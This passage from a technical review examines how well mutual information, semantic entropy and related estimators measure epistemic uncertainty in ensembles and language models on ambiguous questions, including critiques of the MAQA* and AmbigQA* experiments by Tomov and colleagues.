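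Even when the posterior is perfect, mutual information can be wrong about a single case. For Urn I, the mutual information of 0.20 is an average of divergences that range from zero to 0.69, depending on the mixture. The proposition therefore rules out using mutual information to measure the error on one question, but not using it as the expected error.

Kotelevskii and Panov also show that mutual information is one of several estimates we can get by substituting ensemble members for the unknown truth. The table shows these estimates for the ensemble whose members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

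| Stand-in for the truth | Prediction under test | Name of the estimate | Estimated EU |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A random member | The average | Mutual information | 0.37 |
| The average | A random member | Reverse mutual information | 0.51 |
| A random member | Another random draw from the members | Expected pairwise KL divergence | 0.88 |
| The average | The average | None | 0 |

Mutual information is the right choice for a system that answers with the ensemble's average. A system that answers with one model chosen at random has a larger expected error, because it loses the benefit of averaging. The last row applies when there is only a single prediction. That prediction must also stand in for the truth, so the estimated error is always zero.

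We can state more exactly what an ensemble has to get right. Take all the questions on which the members make a given set of predictions, and suppose that the true distributions average to p̄. The identity for calibrated models then gives a mean epistemic uncertainty of H(p̄) − mean AU, while the mutual information is H(p̄) − mean H(p_θ). Subtracting one from the other leaves

MI − mean EU = mean AU − mean H(p_θ).

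Mutual information is correct on average only if the members' mean entropy matches the true aleatoric uncertainty. In the drug counterexample, the members' entropies are zero and the aleatoric uncertainty is 1.10, so the mutual information is too high by 1.10. An ensemble therefore lacks the same quantity as a single model, the true aleatoric uncertainty, and uses its members' mean entropy in its place.

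Ordinary calibration tests can't check this. In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a stricter test for questions with two possible answers. The test groups questions by the full set of member predictions instead of only their average. Hoarau calls the predictor epistemically calibrated if the average is right within every group, and shows that this happens exactly when the variance of the members equals their mean squared distance from the observed frequency.

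If two members give the first answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 0.16, and the ensemble passes the test if that answer is right half the time. It would pass if the true probability were 0.9 for half the questions and 0.1 for the rest, in which case the mean epistemic uncertainty would be 0.37. It would also pass if every question were evenly split between two right answers, in which case the epistemic uncertainty would be zero. The test can detect a misleading average, but it can't show whether the disagreement reflects real error.

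Hoarau also proves that when a predictor is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its members' predictions gives no information about the label beyond their average. Among questions with the same average prediction, those with more disagreement are not wrong more often. If disagreement helps to find wrong answers, the average predictions must be inaccurate for some groups of questions. Using disagreement this way can be useful in practice, but its success is evidence of miscalibration, not of a faithful posterior.

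### Real ensembles and posterior samples

The Bayesian reply depends on the ensemble members being spread out like samples from a posterior. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which successful training removes that spread. A hidden fair coin selects one of two answers, which then occurs 90 per cent of the time. The available data contain no information about how the coin landed. A Bayesian would therefore give equal weight to two possible probabilities for the first answer, 0.9 and 0.1, so the mutual information is 0.37 nats.

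Young trained ensembles of eight small neural networks on this problem. Without access to the coin, a network minimizes its expected loss by predicting 0.5, and every member learned to do so. The measured disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training, while the correct value stayed at 0.37. Training gradually erased the random differences that came from the networks' starting points.

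The same thing could happen with language models. If their training text is evenly divided between two answers, several good models may all give each answer a probability of one half. The ensemble's mutual information is then zero whether both answers are right or only one is. The ensemble was meant to distinguish these cases, but when only one answer is right, the models' shared ignorance still looks like ambiguity.

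Disagreement can also be too high. Young analyses linear models with more parameters than training examples, where many parameter settings fit the data perfectly. Training changes the parameters only in directions that the data constrain and leaves the other directions at their random starting values. The variance of the ensemble's predictions is then proportional to α², where α is the scale of the starting values. A Bayesian's variance is proportional to τ², where τ is the scale of the prior. The ensemble's variance is therefore four times the Bayesian's if α is twice τ, and a quarter of it if α is half of τ. Ensembles of 256 linear models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9 per cent.

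Young acknowledges that some procedures make ensembles behave like posterior samples, such as drawing the starting values from the prior and adjusting the training to match. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, also describes a case in which an ordinary ensemble has the same form as the true posterior, but it requires a network of exactly the right kind and unlimited data. The members then differ only in the order of their internal units and make identical predictions, so this match is little help for measuring disagreement.

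Rügamer's main result is about networks larger than the task needs. Many parameter settings in such a network produce the same predictions, so uncertainty about the parameters remains even with unlimited data. Mutual information does not measure this uncertainty, which is an advantage for judging answers, because a difference between two models doesn't matter to the user if it never changes an answer.

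Ensembles of language models depart further from the theory, because few people can afford to train many large models from scratch. Tomov and colleagues instead used three existing models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, as approximate posterior samples, and found that ranking ambiguous questions by the models' mutual information worked little better than chance. This is strong evidence against using existing models this way, but weaker evidence against mutual information itself, because three models from different companies are not samples from a posterior.

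### The limits of small ensembles

Even a well-constructed ensemble can show only a limited amount of disagreement. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) gives the limit as the logarithm of the number of members or the number of possible answers, whichever is smaller. Disagreement is therefore at most 0.69 for two models and 1.10 for three, although the divergence from the truth has no such limit.

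Aldomà and colleagues derive a similar limit of log M for M members and illustrate it with five image classifiers. They trained the classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on a mixture in which a fifth of the images were house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high predictive entropy, but their mutual information was not systematically higher than that of the familiar images. Mutual information also rose with the estimated aleatoric uncertainty.

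The entropies in this illustration had to lie within the limits, because the limits are a theorem. The more informative result is that disagreement didn't single out the unfamiliar images. Disagreement among five models can be as high as 1.61, so having too few models need not be the reason. The models may have made similar predictions for images that none of them had learned to recognize.

Christensen and colleagues found that when every member of an ensemble is certain, only a few values of mutual information are possible, because the average prediction depends only on how many members choose each answer. With three members, the value is zero if all agree, 0.64 if one disagrees with the other two, and 1.10 if all three differ. A value between zero and 0.64 requires at least one member to be unsure, which adds to the estimated aleatoric uncertainty.

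For example, suppose two members give an answer probability 1 and a third gives it 0.9, with 0.1 on the only alternative. The average puts 0.967 on the answer, and its entropy is 0.15, of which 0.11 counts as aleatoric and 0.04 is mutual information. A very large ensemble could have the same average because one member in thirty gave the alternative probability 1 and the rest gave it 0. All 0.15 would then be mutual information, but three members can't represent such a small minority.

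In an ensemble of N members, every combination that is impossible only because of the ensemble's size has an aleatoric uncertainty of at most log(2)/N, which is 0.23 for three members and 0.07 for ten. Christensen and colleagues prove the exact boundary for two possible answers. For more than two, they conjecture it and support the conjecture with simulations.

The restriction could help explain why mutual information shrinks as networks grow. Christensen and colleagues tested networks with between 4 million and 41 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Mutual information fell to about 20 per cent of the total uncertainty in the largest network. Larger networks make more confident predictions, and when predictions are nearly certain, most of a small ensemble's uncertainty has to be counted as aleatoric. Adding members to the ensemble raised the epistemic share,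 as the theory predicts, but Christensen and colleagues do not claim that the geometry is the only cause.

### Ignorance, error and reducibility

The disagreement over mutual information is partly about what "epistemic uncertainty" should mean. Tomov and colleagues define it as the actual error in a prediction, which depends on the truth. Bayesians treat it as a state of knowledge, which doesn't require anyone to know the truth. So if a model guesses correctly by luck, its epistemic uncertainty is zero by Tomov and colleagues' definition but high by the Bayesian one.

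Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information is not a good measure of ignorance either. If a learner knows nothing about a coin and considers every bias equally probable, the mutual information is 0.19. If the learner instead knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, the mutual information is 0.69, the maximum, even though the learner has ruled out nearly every possibility. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures "divergence or conflict" between hypotheses.

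These numbers make sense as expected errors. A 50/50 prediction is certain to be far from the truth for the two-headed or two-tailed coin, but may be close for a coin of unknown bias. The objection is convincing against using mutual information to measure how much a learner knows, but not against using it to forecast how wrong the average prediction is.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether the two kinds of uncertainty should add up to the total. Before a learner has seen any data, total and epistemic uncertainty should arguably both be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, the aleatoric part must be zero, even if the outcomes are random. The difference between total and epistemic uncertainty would then be at best a lower bound on the aleatoric uncertainty, and should rise towards the true value as data accumulate.

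In their experiments with image classifiers, the aleatoric estimate instead began high and fell in three cases out of four. When they made the data noisier, for example by lowering the resolution of the images, mutual information stayed low and almost constant for most of the models, even where accuracy collapsed. The members' entropies evidently include some epistemic uncertainty, as they did in Young's example, so subtracting them removes part of what we want to measure.

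Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think that the two terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are too few for the quantities researchers care about. They start from the decision a model supports and the loss from a bad decision. They define a model's uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under the model's predictions. This is the entropy if the action is a probability forecast scored with the logarithmic loss, and the variance if it is a single number scored by squared error. They distinguish this uncertainty from the part of it that more data would remove, from the model's actual performance, and from the spread in the data.

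In these terms, KL(p\*‖p) counts as a measure of performance, because computing it requires a reference distribution. Mutual information estimates how far the model's entropy would fall with unlimited data. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did when the model learned about more diabetes drugs and its entropy rose while its error fell.

Even under ideal conditions, mutual information can be a poor estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues used simple models that could represent the truth and updated them exactly by Bayes' rule. With few observations, mutual information often differed considerably from the actual reduction because the models could not yet simulate future data accurately. The errors shrank with more observations. Mutual information was a better estimate of how much the next observation would reduce uncertainty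 about the model's parameters. That may explain why it works well for choosing which examples to label, a task in which it outperformed predictive entropy.

Young argues against the idea that epistemic uncertainty is whatever more data can remove. In a simpler version of the hidden-coin example, the answer always matches the coin. Knowing the coin would settle the answer, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic by the usual measure, mutual information, which is 0.69. More data of the same kind never reduce this uncertainty, because they are unrelated to the coin, but one observation from a different source reduces it to zero.

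Defining epistemic uncertainty both as mutual information and as the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data is therefore inconsistent. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that requires data from elsewhere. Young accepts that there is no contradiction if "reducible" always meant reducible by some data. But researchers often validate an uncertainty measure by checking that it shrinks as the training set grows, and a correct measure could fail that check. For example, if a language model's training text never mentions a fact, the model may not learn it from any number of similar web pages, only from a document that contains it.

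### Training a model to report its own spread

Running several large models takes a lot of compute, so some researchers train one model to predict both the probabilities and their spread. Such a model, called a second-order predictor, outputs a distribution over possible lists of probabilities, which is narrow when epistemic uncertainty is low and wide when it is high. Evidential deep learning is the best-known family of these methods, and Tomov and colleagues cite it as an encouraging precedent from ordinary classification.

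The training data contain nothing to compare the spread of the models' predictions with. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that observed outcomes can show whether a probability is right because they come from the true distribution. Learning a distribution over probabilities in the same way would require a sample of different true probabilities for one input, but each input has only one.

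Many evidential methods use a loss that averages over the predicted distribution, and this loss rewards false certainty. Suppose one white bean and one black bean have been drawn from Peirce's bag. A predictor that splits its probability equally between proportions of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average logarithmic loss of 1.20 on these two beans, while one that puts all its probability on 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Spreading probability around 0.5 always increases the loss, so the predictor with the lowest loss puts all its probability on 0.5 after two beans, just as it would after a thousand evenly split beans.

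Other methods apply the loss only to the average of the predicted distribution. A distribution concentrated entirely at 0.5 then has the same loss as one split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that the best solution under such a loss is not unique. As before, the spread is non-identifiable because the loss depends only on the average prediction.

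The usual remedy is a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the distribution from becoming too narrow. Bengs and colleagues note that with the logarithmic loss and a penalty for moving away from a prior, the best solution is the Bayesian posterior. This approach is principled, but it makes the reported uncertainty depend on the prior, especially when data are scarce. In practice, developers also choose the penalty's strength.

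Jürgens and colleagues compare the learned spread with a reference distribution that represents how wide the spread should be. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) summarizes their result as showing that, for any source of data, the two differ at some penalty strength. They may match at another strength, but the developer has no evident way to find it from the labels.

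A poorly scaled spread may still be useful for ranking inputs. Jürgens and colleagues observe that detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires scoring them higher than familiar ones, and many reported successes of evidential methods are on tasks of this kind. But deciding how much of a model's uncertainty comes from ambiguity requires the actual amounts.

The problem would be easier if each input came with many observed outcomes. Bengs and colleagues note that tossing one coin many times reveals its bias, whereas in ordinary machine learning each input typically has one label. Learning from such data requires assuming that similar inputs have similar probabilities. The two diabetes questions show how this assumption can fail, because they are close in subject and wording, yet one has a single right answer and the other has several.

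## Experiments with estimated answer distributions

Checking an estimator against KL(p\*‖p) requires a value for p\*, which a single recorded answer per question can't provide. Tomov and colleagues therefore estimated p\* by counting how often each right answer appears in text. They built MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553 questions) from MAQA and AmbigQA, two existing collections of questions with several right answers. With these estimates they could calculate a model's epistemic uncertainty on ambiguous questions and check whether entropy, or any other score, ranked the questions correctly.

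### Counting facts in Wikipedia

GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each question to ask for one answer. A question about the essential components of the fire triangle became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" It also extracted a keyword from each question, such as its subject. Tomov and colleagues then searched English Wikipedia for passages that contained both the keyword and one of the right answers. They had divided the encyclopedia into about 65 million passages, averaging 65 words each.

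A passage can contain both terms without stating the fact. For example, a sentence calling Steve Jobs the chief executive of Apple doesn't answer the question of who founded it. Tomov and colleagues therefore used another language model, Gemma 3 12B Instruct, to check whether the fact followed from each passage, and counted only the passages that passed. The search stopped at 1,000 passages per answer, a limit it rarely reached. They dropped a question if any of its right answers had a count of zero.

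For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, or 88 in total. Dividing by the total gives

p\* = (31/88, 32/88, 25/88) ≈ (0.35, 0.36, 0.28),

with an entropy of 1.09, just under the maximum of 1.10 for three answers. (The values of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36 used earlier come from a separate illustration in the same paper.) A question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen* had 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna. The estimated probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33, and the entropy is 0.63.

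AmbigQA\* is less ambiguous than MAQA\*. Its aleatoric uncertainty averages 0.64, compared with 1.11 for MAQA\*. A question with two equally likely answers would have an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.69. The average answer count is 56 in AmbigQA\* and 115 in MAQA\*, but the standard deviations are much larger than the averages, so many of the estimates must come from only a few passages.

Tomov and colleagues repeated the counting on two larger text collections, RedPajama-V1 (an open imitation of the Llama models' training data) and The Pile. They could not run the entailment check on either. On The Pile, they matched named entities instead of keywords, which yielded only 120 questions for MAQA\* and 861 for AmbigQA\* because the software often found no entity to match.

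Tomov and colleagues compared the distributions estimated from the three sources using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and ranges from 0 to 0.69. Between Wikipedia and the other two sources, it averaged 0.05 and 0.06 on MAQA\* and 0.07 and 0.09 on AmbigQA\*. They consider these values low. For comparison, the divergence between a 50/50 split and an 80/20 split is 0.05. Most questions are below the average and a few are far above it, so the sources typically agree more closely than this example suggests. Still, if a model predicts 80/20, matching one source exactly, its epistemic uncertainty measured against another source that gives 50/50 is 0.22.

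### The test and its main results

Tomov and colleagues ran the main test on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned ("instruct") version. They sampled 30 answers per question, grouped them by meaning to estimate p, and calculated KL(p\*‖p). They then computed the concordance score of seven estimators. For an unambiguous comparison, they used the first 2,000 questions of TriviaQA, treating each as having one right answer.

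Three of the estimators measure variation in the model's answers: semantic entropy, SAR, and maximum sentence probability, which uses the probability of the most likely answer that a search finds. A fourth, iterative prompting, tests whether the model changes its answer after seeing an earlier one in the prompt. Two more are probes, small models trained to predict epistemic uncertainty from the hidden states at the end of the question. The seventh is the mutual information of an ensemble of the three models.

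The table shows scores for the base version of Gemma 3 12B, except in the last row, which shows scores for the ensemble of base models.

| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Maximum sentence probability | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| SAR | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
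| Neural-network probe | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy orders 91 out of 100 pairs of questions correctly. On MAQA\*, it orders 55 correctly, compared with 50 for random guessing. The other models show a similar drop. Across all six, semantic entropy scores between 0.52 and 0.59 on MAQA\* and between 0.57 and 0.67 on AmbigQA\*. The ensemble of instruct models does no better than the ensemble of base models on MAQA\*, at 0.50, and only slightly better on AmbigQA\*, at 0.60.

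Tomov and colleagues describe these results as close to random and write that no estimator significantly outperforms a random baseline. That is accurate for the ensembles on MAQA\*, but too strong for AmbigQA\*. A score unrelated to epistemic uncertainty would typically have a concordance within about 0.015 of 0.5 on 468 questions, and within about 0.007 on 2,553 (ignoring ties). The concordance of 0.66 on AmbigQA\* is far outside that range, so the relationship there is weak but not due to chance.

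The signal on AmbigQA\* is clearer when the task is separating questions with low epistemic uncertainty from the rest. With the boundary at log 1.5, or 0.41, semantic entropy from Gemma 3 12B separates the two groups with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. The same test gives 0.95 on TriviaQA and 0.54 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues attribute the better result on AmbigQA\* to its many questions with almost no aleatoric uncertainty, where p\* is close to a corner of the triangle.

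The probes don't fit the general pattern well. Both outscored semantic entropy on MAQA\* for all six models, and the linear probe for the base version of Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.65 on both TriviaQA and MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the probes' lower scores that hidden states contain no signal about epistemic uncertainty beyond what the predictive distribution provides.

Part of the probes' advantage over entropy may come from their training on MAQA\* questions whose epistemic uncertainty was known, whereas entropy isn't trained. But with three-fold cross-validation, each probe learned from about 312 MAQA\* questions, which is little data for finding a pattern in thousands of hidden-state values. Lack of data can't fully explain the low scores, though, since none of the six models' linear probes scored higher on AmbigQA\*, which is more than five times as large. The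 experiment shows that two simple probes are unreliable under ambiguity, but hidden states may still contain information about epistemic uncertainty.

### Scores by level of ambiguity

Some of the drop from 0.91 to 0.55 between TriviaQA and MAQA\* could reflect differences other than ambiguity, because their questions come from different sources and cover different subjects. Comparing questions within one dataset avoids most of this problem. Tomov and colleagues sorted questions by H(p\*) and found that the scores fell as ambiguity rose. Among the most ambiguous questions, the scores were below 0.5, so higher entropy tended to go with lower epistemic uncertainty.

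The below-chance score matches the mathematical prediction for cases where several answers are almost equally right, so the reversal described earlier for uniform truths also appears in real data.

A score of about 0.5 for a whole dataset could mean that entropy and epistemic uncertainty are unrelated, or that their relationship is positive for some questions and negative for others, so that the two cancel out. The results by ambiguity level support the second interpretation, at least in part. If so, a method that could roughly estimate how ambiguous a question is might recover some of the lost signal from the same predictions, by treating high entropy as a warning where the relationship is positive and low entropy as a warning where it is negative.

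### Larger models, worse scores

The drop in performance on MAQA\* grows as models improve. The next table gives the scores of semantic entropy for the four sizes of Gemma 3.

| Model size | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

As the model grows, entropy becomes a better guide to epistemic uncertainty on unambiguous questions but a worse one on MAQA\*. The smallest model often guesses, so its entropy and its error are high together. A larger model has more often learned several right answers, so more of its entropy reflects real ambiguity.

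Counting errors in the estimate of p\* may also contribute. As a model gets closer to the truth, its epistemic uncertainty shrinks, and these errors make up a larger share of the measured divergence. If a model matched the truth exactly, the measured divergence would be all error, and an estimator could rank the questions better than chance only by predicting that error. The low score of the 27-billion-parameter model could therefore overstate how badly entropy performs. But noise alone would pull scores towards 0.5, so it can't easily explain why they fall below 0.5 on highly ambiguous questions.

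On AmbigQA\*, entropy remains modestly informative at every model size, with scores between 0.65 and 0.69. The steep decline comes from one dataset of 468 questions and one family of models, so it needs testing on other datasets and model families.

### Entropy collapse after instruction tuning

Entropy has a different problem in instruct models, because their answers hardly vary. Tomov and colleagues found that entropy was close to zero for most questions, including ambiguous ones, and that average epistemic uncertainty was substantially higher than in the base models. If a model gives the same answer 30 times to each of two questions, both entropies are zero, so entropy cannot rank one question above the other.

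The collapse can make entropy less informative even without ambiguity. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.91 for the base version of Gemma 3 12B but 0.76 for the instruct version. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.73. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.80 to 0.84, so instruction tuning doesn't always make entropy less informative. Huang and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that tuned models make many more confident errors points to the same weakness.

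Training may not be the only cause of the collapse. Tomov and colleagues used each model's default sampling settings because users are likely to do the same, and these defaults differ between base and instruct versions. The top-k and top-p settings stop a model from choosing unlikely words, which reduces the variety of its answers. The prompts also differed, with base models seeing four worked examples, one of which named Saturn as a planet with rings, and instruct models receiving only an instruction to answer with one word or phrase. Running both versions with the same sampling settings would show how much of the collapse comes from training.

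Collapsing onto a single answer is not always a fault. If somebody asks for one component of the fire triangle, "heat" is a good answer every time. A model that always gives it has large epistemic uncertainty on MAQA\* only because the experiment requires it to reproduce the whole distribution of answers in Wikipedia.

### Is text frequency the right truth?

Tomov and colleagues give two reasons for estimating p\* from text. First, earlier studies found that language models do better on facts that appear often in their training data, and that their output probabilities correlate with how often the relevant terms occur together. Second, an ideal model with unlimited data would, in theory, reproduce the distribution it was trained on, so any remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric. On this view, text is a better source for p\* than human labels, which might differ from the training data.

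The theoretical argument has a gap because an ideal language model would reproduce how often each answer follows a question like the one in the prompt, while the experiment measures how often Wikipedia passages state each fact. For example, a passage that lists heat, fuel and oxygen adds one to all three counts, but a person asked for a single component has to choose one. Even with unlimited training, p might therefore differ from the estimated p\*, and the experiment would count the difference as epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that, to their knowledge, nobody has shown that language models approach these counts as their training data grow.

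Frequency can also differ from correctness. Elsa has about twice as many passages as Anna, but Anna is, if anything, the better answer, because Elsa is queen for most of the film. Text frequency is a defensible target for base models, which are trained to imitate text, but it is harder to justify for instruct models, which developers deliberately train to do something else.

The meaning of p\* has shifted in later work. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the distribution that infinitely many competent annotators would produce, and cites Tomov and colleagues for the framework. The paper then accepts either disagreement among annotators or distributions from text as a measure of ambiguity, and uses MAQA\* as one of its tests. These two sources could give different distributions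 for the same question. A panel asked to name one princess from *Frozen* might split evenly, or might choose Elsa nine times out of ten.

Some of the passages that passed the entailment check are also odd evidence. For a question asking for a main cast member of the television series *The Big Valley*, a passage about a joke in the film *Airplane!* counted in favour of Barbara Stanwyck. For a question about the Unforgivable Curses in the Harry Potter books, a page listing the meanings of the word "Imperio" counted as evidence. Both answers are right, so the check succeeded in confirming facts, but it's hard to see why a joke in a film should make one cast member a more probable answer than another.

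When the original datasets omit right answers, the measured epistemic uncertainty is too high. If a model puts half its probability on right answers that are not listed, the listed answers share at most the other half, so the measured epistemic uncertainty is at least log 2, or 0.69, even if the model has made no mistake. A model that spreads probability over many unlisted right answers will also tend to have high entropy. Incomplete lists could therefore make entropy look like a better estimator of epistemic uncertainty than it is.

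As a first check, Tomov and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia counts with counts from RedPajama and The Pile. For Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy scored 0.55 on MAQA\* with RedPajama and 0.53 with The Pile, compared with 0.55 with Wikipedia. On AmbigQA\*, it scored 0.65 and 0.60, compared with 0.66. The choice of text evidently matters little to the main conclusion, but all three estimates rely on frequency in text, so comparing them can't test whether frequency is the right measure.

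For the second check, they treated the counts as uncertain evidence about p\*. They added one to every count and averaged the epistemic uncertainty over the distributions that could plausibly have produced the data. This lowered the score of semantic entropy from 0.55 to 0.50 on MAQA\* and from 0.66 to 0.56 on AmbigQA\*. When they gave the observed counts 100 times as much weight, the scores returned to 0.55 and 0.65.

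Tomov and colleagues take the lower scores as further support for their findings. This support is limited because adding one to every count makes the estimated truth more even. Counts of 3 and 1, for example, change from a 75/25 split to 67/33. Entropy performs worse when the truth is more even, so the adjustment may partly explain the lower scores. The check does show that the AmbigQA\* results depend noticeably on how much we trust small counts.

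Neither check covers the ensemble, although the appendix tables have columns headed "MI" that could be mistaken for its scores. For Gemma 3 12B, the values in these columns are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.66, which are the scores of iterative prompting in the main results. The ensemble's scores there are 0.85, 0.51 and 0.58. The columns are probably labelled "MI" because iterative prompting also estimates a kind of mutual information.

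### Right answers that never appear in the sample

As the fire-triangle example showed, the measured epistemic uncertainty depends on the floor probability of 0.01 given to right answers missing from the sample. The table shows this effect for the *Frozen* question, with four possible sets of 30 answers and a floor of 0.01 or 0.001.

| The model's 30 answers | Entropy H(p) | EU with a floor of 0.01 | EU with a floor of 0.001 |
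|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 Elsa, 15 Anna | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 30 Elsa | 0 | 0.87 | 1.62 |
| 30 Anna | 0 | 2.47 | 4.02 |
| 30 Cinderella | 0 | 3.97 | 6.28 |

The last three predictions all have zero entropy, but their epistemic uncertainties range from 0.87 to 3.97 with the original floor. Two of the three contain only right answers. A model that always answers "Anna" is never wrong, yet its measured epistemic uncertainty is more than 60 per cent as high as that of a model that always names a princess from another film. Many predictions look like this after entropy collapse, and their measured epistemic uncertainty depends mainly on the floor and on how common the chosen answer is in Wikipedia.

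Changing the floor can also reverse the order of two questions, which would change the concordance score. Suppose the first question's two answers have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the model gives only the first answer. Its entropy is zero, and its epistemic uncertainty is 0.14 with a floor of 0.01. The second question's two answers have true probabilities of 0.5 each, and the model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Its entropy is 0.50 and its epistemic uncertainty is 0.22, so entropy ranks the pair correctly. With a floor of 0.001, the first question's epistemic uncertainty rises to 0.37, above the second's, so entropy now ranks the pair incorrectly.

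The floor of 0.01 can be too low or too high. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.05, that answer will be missing from 30 samples about 21 per cent of the time, and the floor will then understate its probability by a factor of five. For an answer that the model would almost never give, 0.01 is far too high. Top-k and top-p sampling also remove the least likely words, so some answers may have had a probability of zero in the experiment. Repeating the analysis with several floors would take little effort and would show how much the reported scores depend on the floor.

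The printed formula for p adds up the model's own probabilities for the sampled answers in each group. Likely answers already appear more often in the sample, so the formula as written counts their probability twice. With three one-word answers whose probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a large sample would give estimates of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. This is the sharpened copy from the earlier discussion of caps on ambiguity, with β equal to 2. Counting each distinct answer only once removes the problem, and the code may well do this. If it doesn't, the values of both entropy and epistemic uncertainty would be off, and some of the low entropy could come from the formula. The test of one against the other would still be valid, because both are computed from the same estimate of p.

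### Later tests and newer models

The largest model in the concordance tests has 27 billion parameters. Tomov and colleagues also plotted the average entropy and epistemic uncertainty of GPT-4.1 mini, but these averages don't show whether its entropy ranks questions correctly. The results for Gemma 3 suggest that entropy would do no better in larger models on questions like those in MAQA\*. Applying that trend to today's leading models is a guess, since they differ from Gemma in training as well as in size.

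In 2025, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS listed an earlier version of the study, *Entropy Is Not Enough*, which used two datasets and reported the same near-random performance. Tomov and colleagues posted the longer paper in November 2025 and revised it in January 2026.

*Why Don't You Know?* is the closest thing to a replication. It compares single-answer and multi-answer versions of the same 539 questions, which removes differences in subject between datasets, but it measures whether answers are correct instead of how far p is from p\*. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer versions and 0.429 on the multi-answer ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Scores were also lower on questions with several answers in a smaller test of two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, though that test could include only methods that work without the models'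 probabilities. The decline is therefore not just a result of comparing TriviaQA with MAQA\*. Semantic entropy still scored well above chance on the multi-answer versions, as we might expect when any right answer counts as a success.

More surprisingly, semantic entropy scored well in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) on questions where it had been close to useless. In this study, three of the four MAQA\* researchers asked instruct models for a full list of possible answers with a probability for each. They drew 20 such responses per question, averaged the stated probabilities, and measured the KL divergence between p\* and the average. On the same scale from random to perfect, semantic entropy predicted this divergence with scores of 0.70 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.62 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.47 for Qwen3 4B and 0.65 for Qwen3 30B.

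The result is compatible with the non-identifiability proof because the task has changed. Each response is now a whole distribution over answers, and only one distribution, p\*, is correct, even when the question has several correct answers. If the model's distributions vary between responses, most of them must be wrong, so variation is again evidence of error, as it is for TriviaQA.

Missing answers probably account for some of the improvement too. In this experiment, the average divergence ranged from 5.0 to 10.4 across models. A floor of 0.01 would have limited it to 4.6, so Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann must have penalized missing answers much more heavily than in the first study. With that penalty, the largest divergences come from questions where the model leaves out most of the right answers. On those questions, a model is also likely to guess and give a different list each time,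 much as the smallest Gemma model did in the original test. Scoring both kinds of prompt with the same floor would show how much of the gain comes from asking for a distribution.

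## Experiments scored by correctness and by human disagreement

Estimating a true answer distribution takes a lot of work, and most studies of uncertainty don't use one. Some test whether an uncertainty score is higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and others test whether it is higher where human annotators disagree. Neither test measures KL(p\*‖p), so a score can do well on both and still measure epistemic uncertainty poorly.

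### What a correctness label measures

Let A be the set of right answers to a question, and p(A) the total probability that the model gives them. The epistemic uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

KL(p\*‖p) = −log p(A) + KL(p\*‖p_A),

where p_A is the prediction after we drop the wrong answers and rescale the rest to add up to 1. The first part depends only on how often a sampled answer would be wrong, which is 1 − p(A). The second part measures how badly the model divides its probability among the right answers. Correctness labels contain no information about the second part, because any right answer counts as a success.

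If a question has one right answer, the second part is zero, and a correctness label is a noisy measurement of the epistemic uncertainty. For example, an epistemic uncertainty of 0.51 means a sampled answer will be wrong 40 per cent of the time. If a question has several right answers, the two targets can differ. The table uses the diabetes drugs again, with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and adds a fourth drug that is a wrong answer.

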